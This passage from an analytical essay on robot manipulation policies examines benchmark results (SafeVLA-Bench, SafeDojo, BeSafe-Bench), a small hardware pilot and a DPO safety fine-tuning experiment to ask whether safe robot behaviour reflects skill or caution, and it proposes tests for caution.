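The best model completed more than twice as many tasks as the worst, but the share of successes that were safe barely differed among the models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result resembles the reward-only rows from SafeLIBERO, where further training changed how often the arm succeeded but had little effect on how safely it succeeded.

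### Unsafe successes in SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench offers a larger comparison. It is unrelated to the SafeVLA training method and doesn't test it. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies for 800 episodes each on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nine on RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen. They scored the recordings afterwards, so the safety checks couldn't affect what the policies did.

An episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any limit that applies to the task. For example, it mustn't press on anything with more than 200 newtons, push a neighbouring object more than 5 mm or tilt a held object more than 15 degrees while carrying it. A limit doesn't apply when the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. The benchmark also measures how serious each violation is:

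severity = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit))

For contact force, the severe value is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons therefore has a severity of 0.005, and any force of 400 newtons or more has a severity of 1.

Skill and safety are clearly related in the results. Across LIBERO and the four RoboCasa-365 policies tested on the same starting states, 58% of failed episodes were unsafe, compared with 22% of successful ones. Some of this relation comes from hard tasks, which reduce both success and safety. When pairs of policies tested on the same group of tasks were compared, the more successful policy was also the safer one in about two-thirds of pairs.

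But even the 15 tabletop policies (of 18) that succeeded in more than 90% of episodes were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes, 24.8 points more than OpenVLA-7B, but was safe in fewer (72.0% against 77.4%). The difference in safety came from successful runs, of which 25% were unsafe for GR00T-N1.7 and 16% for OpenVLA-7B. Average severity was nearly the same for both because OpenVLA-7B more often bent the robot's arm into itself, which counts as maximum severity.

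The types of violation help explain where the argument works and where it fails. Averaging the published rates over the four groups of LIBERO tasks gives:

| Violation | Three policies below 90% success | Fifteen policies above 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits itself | 7.8% of episodes | 0.8% |
| Contact force above 200 newtons | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| Neighbouring object moves more than 5 mm | 8.1% | 8.2% |

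An arm that runs into itself is likely to fail at its task, so the task reward discourages self-collision, and the more successful policies almost never collided with themselves. Nudging the salt shaker next to the target usually has no effect on success, and the more successful policies nudged it just as often as the others. Step 3 therefore seems to hold only for constraints whose violation makes the task likely to fail. However, the less successful group contains only three policies, and they differ from the rest in more than skill.

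The kitchen results support the argument even less. Five policies started from the same states, and their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their safety rates stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. For each policy, between 45.5% and 47.5% of successes were unsafe, so almost half of the extra successes that came with greater skill were unsafe too.

These rates depend heavily on where Fan and colleagues set the limits. On LIBERO, the average safety rate of 78.1% falls to 60.9% if the force limit is 100 newtons and rises to 87.0% if it is 500. With all the limits relaxed, it reaches 94.9%. Many of the force violations last only one control step (a twentieth of a second), and the simulator doesn't model such brief impacts reliably. Even if a force must exceed the limit for two steps to count as a violation, the 15 most successful policies are unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes. The exact percentages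 are therefore uncertain, but successful episodes with violations still occur under a stricter definition.

### A small test on hardware

Fan and colleagues also ran a pilot on an SO-101, a cheap physical arm. They fine-tuned a policy called SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations from the same arm, then had it put four kinds of packaged goods in a box, ten times each. The arm had no calibrated force sensors. One of the researchers checked the videos for two violations: moving another object, and letting the target slip or fall before it was over the box.

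The arm succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, and 4 of those successes were unsafe. With so few trials, the true share of successes that are unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. In all four unsafe successes, the target slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box. This looks like a lack of skill, since the robot gains nothing from a slipping grip. The arm moved another object in five trials, and four of those trials failed. Unlike the simulated results, these results mostly support the view that safety problems on robots are skill problems.

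The pilot also shows how a missing skill can go unnoticed in simulation. None of the 18 policies, including a version of SmolVLA, broke the grip limit in any simulated LIBERO episode. On the SO-101, the target slipped or fell early in 6 of the 28 trials in which the arm lifted it. The arms, the objects and the definitions of slipping differed, so comparing these results doesn't measure transfer. But a team that relied on the simulated results would have had no warning about slipping.

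### Is gentle handling a skill nobody taught?

Someone who thinks caution is skill can reply that leaving neighbouring objects alone is another skill, and that the policies in SafeVLA-Bench had no incentive in training to learn it. Fan and colleagues themselves point out that current training and evaluation don't penalise an unsafe path to the goal. On this view, a policy that knocks the salt shaker lacks training rather than care, because it has been trained thousands of times to reach the target but never to reach past a salt shaker.

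If the policy needs separate training to handle things gently, as the reply implies, then the task reward didn't incentivize that skill, and step 3 fails for this constraint. Step 4 could still hold, because the separate training might add only precision.

Fan and colleagues' last experiment helps test the reply. They used π0.5, which succeeded in 99.5% of test episodes on one group of LIBERO tasks and was safe in 85.0%. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting positions. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of the successes were unsafe, nearly always because the robot had moved a neighbouring object. They then made 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting position.

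They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one example over another. For each pair, the main part of the training loss is

log(1 + exp(β[(ℓ_safe − ℓ⁰_safe) − (ℓ_unsafe − ℓ⁰_unsafe)]))

Here ℓ is the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of a run, ℓ⁰ is the same error for the original policy, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one. Both runs succeeded, so the preference comes entirely from the safety labels.

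| Further training of π0.5 | Success | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| DPO, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Extra practice at the task didn't help. Imitating safe successes added one percentage point, or two episodes out of 200, while using DPO to compare safe with unsafe successes added nearly six. The team ran each imitation method only once, and the three DPO runs varied from 88.5% to 94.5%, so the size of DPO's advantage is uncertain.

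Two other findings suggest that π0.5 could already handle objects gently. Of the 202 unsafe successes, 170 had a safe counterpart from the same starting position, so the policy sometimes completed the task safely from there. One DPO run took only 53 minutes on a single graphics processor, which seems little enough tuning for π0.5 to count as capable by Shah and colleagues' test.

That doesn't settle the matter, because an unreliable robot also sometimes succeeds safely. If the arm's path varies by a few centimetres from run to run, some runs will miss the salt shaker by luck. DPO may have widened the arm's margin around neighbouring objects, or it may have made the path steadier, which would be skill. Measuring how far the arm passed from those objects before and after training would show which. In one task, π0.5 had unsafe successes but no safe ones from three starting positions, so it may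 have lacked the ability to do the task safely from there.

Safety training made the policy safer with very little loss of task success. Success fell by 0.8 points on average, fewer than two episodes in 200, and one of the three runs succeeded in every episode. The untaught-skill reply therefore holds up fairly well for π0.5, since the experiment didn't require the policy to sacrifice task success for safety.

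### What would show caution beyond skill

If precision can explain a robot's few constraint violations, a team looking for caution has to create situations where precision isn't enough to prevent them. Recognising a danger still takes skill, so the tests below check whether the robot, having recognised one, gives something up to avoid it.

The most direct test is to make the safer option earn less reward. Suppose the wheeled robot can drive through a narrow gap or take a detour round it. A robot that is precise but not cautious takes the gap, because the detour earns it no extra reward. If the robot takes the detour, the team can lengthen it a metre at a time until the robot switches to the gap. The detour's length at that point shows roughly how much reward the robot will give up to reduce the risk.

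SafeVLA may have given up some task success to avoid collisions on SafeLIBERO's longest tasks, which involve moving two objects. Compared with the shared starting model, its collision-free episodes rose from 75.5% to 80%, while success fell from 45% to 38%. But training could also have made the arm worse at long tasks, so a fall in success is weak evidence of such a trade-off unless the team can show that the robot chose the slower or less rewarding option.

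To count as cautious, the policy itself must also trade task success for safety. The *SafeDojo* comparison included AEGIS, a separate program that changes a policy's commands when they would bring the arm too close to an obstacle. With AEGIS, collision-free episodes rose from 63.9% to 81.5%, and success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. The robot as a whole gave up a lot of success for safety, but AEGIS imposed that trade on an unchanged policy.

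Another test is to raise the robot's uncertainty and see whether it slows down or widens its margin. In the earlier example of the taped line, doubling the scatter nearly doubled the best margin. A team could add noise to the laser scanner and measure the margin the robot aims for, as long as the policy's observations contain some sign of the noise. The hazard should be one that the task reward ignores, because otherwise the robot may slow down just to avoid failing the task.

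In BeSafe-Bench, Li and colleagues added hazards to LIBERO tasks and found that task completion generally fell less than safety did. They suggest that the simulated arms often kept following their learned paths instead of adapting to the danger. The experiment did not vary the robots' uncertainty, but it gives little reason to expect these policies to slow down when they are unsure.

A cautious robot should also decline a task when there is no safe way to do it. One RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, may have no safe solution, since every successful run by every policy broke at least one limit, though Fan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove a safe run is impossible. Their policies hardly ever declined to begin. In 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group, the robot touched something in every episode. In the other 11, it touched nothing in at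 most 7.2% of episodes.

However, a robot that stands still hasn't necessarily declined to do something risky. Li and colleagues found that phone agents had inflated safety scores because they rarely reached the risky step. To rule this out, a team needs to test the robot in two versions of the same scene, one with a safe route and one without. A cautious robot completes the task when there is a safe route and stops when there isn't, while a robot that is stuck or generally timid stops in both versions.

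The last test is whether the robot obeys a constraint that no longer helps with the task. In SafeDojo's experiments, hitting the obstacle could also spoil the task, so the task reward also favored avoiding it. The team could train the wheeled robot to stay clear of both solid boxes and taped outlines on the floor, then test it with outlines alone. Driving over tape doesn't slow the robot down, so a policy that had learned only to maximize task reward would drive straight across.

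The neighbouring objects in SafeVLA-Bench provide a version of this test, and the more successful policies did no better on it. But those policies were never trained with a penalty for moving the objects, so the results show that training for the task didn't produce this kind of caution and leave open whether training with a penalty would. A fairer test of SafeVLA and SafeDojo would repeat the Franka comparison with a light foam block that the arm could push aside without harming the task.
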